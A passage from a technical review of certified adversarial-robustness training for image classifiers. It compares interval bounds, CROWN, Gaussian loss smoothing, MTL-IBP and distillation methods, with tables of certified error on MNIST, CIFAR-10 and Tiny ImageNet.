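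Their most direct evidence concerns discontinuity. They widened the interval bounds before each ReLU by up to 1.5, either by a constant amount or by an amount that jumped as the bounds changed. Constant widening gave a certified error of 22.7%. The jumping version always had tighter bounds, and its certified error was 20.4% with few jumps but 88.7% with a thousand times as many, which is about the error of a network that always answers with the same digit.

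The evidence for sensitivity is less clear. CROWN with interval bounds is discontinuous and highly sensitive, yet it did better than DeepZ, which is continuous, in all six comparisons by Jovanović and colleagues. Continuity and sensitivity alone therefore do not predict the ranking. Jovanović and colleagues also tried many modified relaxations, but none did better than intervals, because improving one property usually worsened another.

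### Smoothing the loss

If the loss surface is the problem, smoothing it should let tighter relaxations train better networks. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) tests this by replacing the loss at the current weights with its average over weights perturbed by Gaussian noise. The paper proves that this average is continuous and differentiable even where the original loss is discontinuous.

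One cannot compute the average exactly, so they estimate its gradient by sampling. Their first method draws a random change to the weights, evaluates the loss with the change added and with it subtracted, and moves the weights towards the lower loss, combining many such pairs in each step. It needs no gradient of the relaxation. The table gives certified errors for a small convolutional network, with the same exact verifier applied to every result:

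                               ordinary gradients       smoothed loss
                               intervals    CROWN     intervals    CROWN
    MNIST, ε = 0.1                8.77%     9.96%       12.98%     8.47%
    MNIST, ε = 0.3               22.77%    33.31%       26.00%    25.72%
    CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255          62.31%    63.28%       65.91%    61.05%
    CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255          74.28%    77.03%       78.25%    77.81%

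Intervals give the best results in every row with ordinary gradients, but CROWN does once smoothing is used. This supports the view that the loss surface causes much of the paradox. Looseness in certification cannot explain the reversal, because the same verifier checked all the networks.

At the larger values of ε, though, ordinary interval training still gave the lowest error of the four. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, smoothing made CROWN slightly worse. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large perturbations require stronger regularisation, which looser bounds provide, but they caution that other factors may also contribute to the paradox.

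Their second method averages the gradients at two randomly perturbed copies of the weights. It only doubles the cost of training, so they could use it on larger networks. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with a network of 281,000 parameters, the certified errors were

    intervals                   54.64%
    CROWN                       46.84%
    MTL-IBP                     46.19%
    CROWN, smoothed             45.09%

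MTL-IBP trains on a weighted average of an attack's loss and the interval bound. Here CROWN beat plain intervals by almost eight points without smoothing, so the paradox does not hold for every network and every ε. The smoothed version did best, but CROWN required too much computation to train the standard benchmark network of 17 million parameters. MTL-IBP reached 36.76% with that network. Balauca and colleagues did not test the dual network's fixed slope.

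### Certified training in 2026

The leading methods use interval bounds together with attacks. In MTL-IBP, the loss is

    α · (interval bound on the loss) + (1 − α) · (loss under attack)

where α is now a weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the lower slope. With α = 0.1 and an attack that finds the worst input, the loss in the worked example would be 0.1 · 2.127 + 0.9 · 0.127, or 0.327. SABR, another leading method, applies intervals to a smaller box around an input found by an attack. Neither loss is a guaranteed upper bound on the adversarial loss.

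Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retuned IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP, and compared the results with published ones. The lowest certified errors in their comparison are

                                 method      clean error    certified error
    MNIST, ε = 0.3               IBP             1.48%           6.00%
    CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255          MTL-IBP        20.13%          35.46%
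    CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255          MTL-IBP        46.65%          64.56%
    Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255     MTL-IBP        60.25%          69.33%

Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of small colour photographs. The figure for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 comes from an earlier publication, and the others come from the retuned networks. For MNIST at ε = 0.1, Balauca and colleagues list a certified error of 1.48%, compared with 3.67% for the dual network in 2018. The 1.48% also comes from a method that combines intervals with attacks.

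Certified error on CIFAR-10 has fallen more than ten points below CROWN-IBP's original result at ε = 2/255, but only 2.4 points below it at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large ε has stalled, since well-tuned IBP remains competitive there.

The figures are also somewhat optimistic, because Kaulen and colleagues tuned their settings on the test set, as is common in this field, to keep their results comparable. When they tuned on separate validation images for CIFAR-10, the results were almost always worse.

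Two papers from 2026 train with a teacher, a network of the same architecture that has already undergone adversarial training. De Palma keeps an existing loss that mixes attacks with interval bounds and adds a term that pulls the new network's activations before the last layer towards the teacher's. This term also mixes the activations under attack with interval bounds on them. The method gives significantly better trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) instead replaces the loss under attack with a term that compares the new network's class probabilities on the attacked input with the teacher's on the original input, and leaves the interval bound unchanged. In a common setup, this raised certified accuracy by up to 5.40 percentage points over matching activations.

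All of this work still uses Theorem 2, because the theorem turns margin bounds from any source into a bound on the loss. De Palma states the same two conditions and credits Wong and Kolter, but takes the margin bounds from intervals.

Backward linear bounds still help in training when ε is small. CROWN-IBP can mix its backward bound with the interval bound in any proportion. On CIFAR-10, Kaulen and colleagues found that ending training with a large share of the backward bound worked best at ε = 2/255, while a share near zero was essential at 8/255. At 2/255, tuned CROWN-IBP had a certified error of 39.06%, compared with 44.01% for tuned IBP.

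Linear bounds play a larger role in verification. Kaulen and colleagues used intervals, CROWN-IBP and CROWN to screen settings with little compute, then used α,β-CROWN for the final certificates. In published results for one MTL-IBP network on CIFAR-10, branch and bound, which splits neurons, reduced the certified error from 48.65% to 36.76% at 2/255 and from 65.36% to 64.56% at 8/255.
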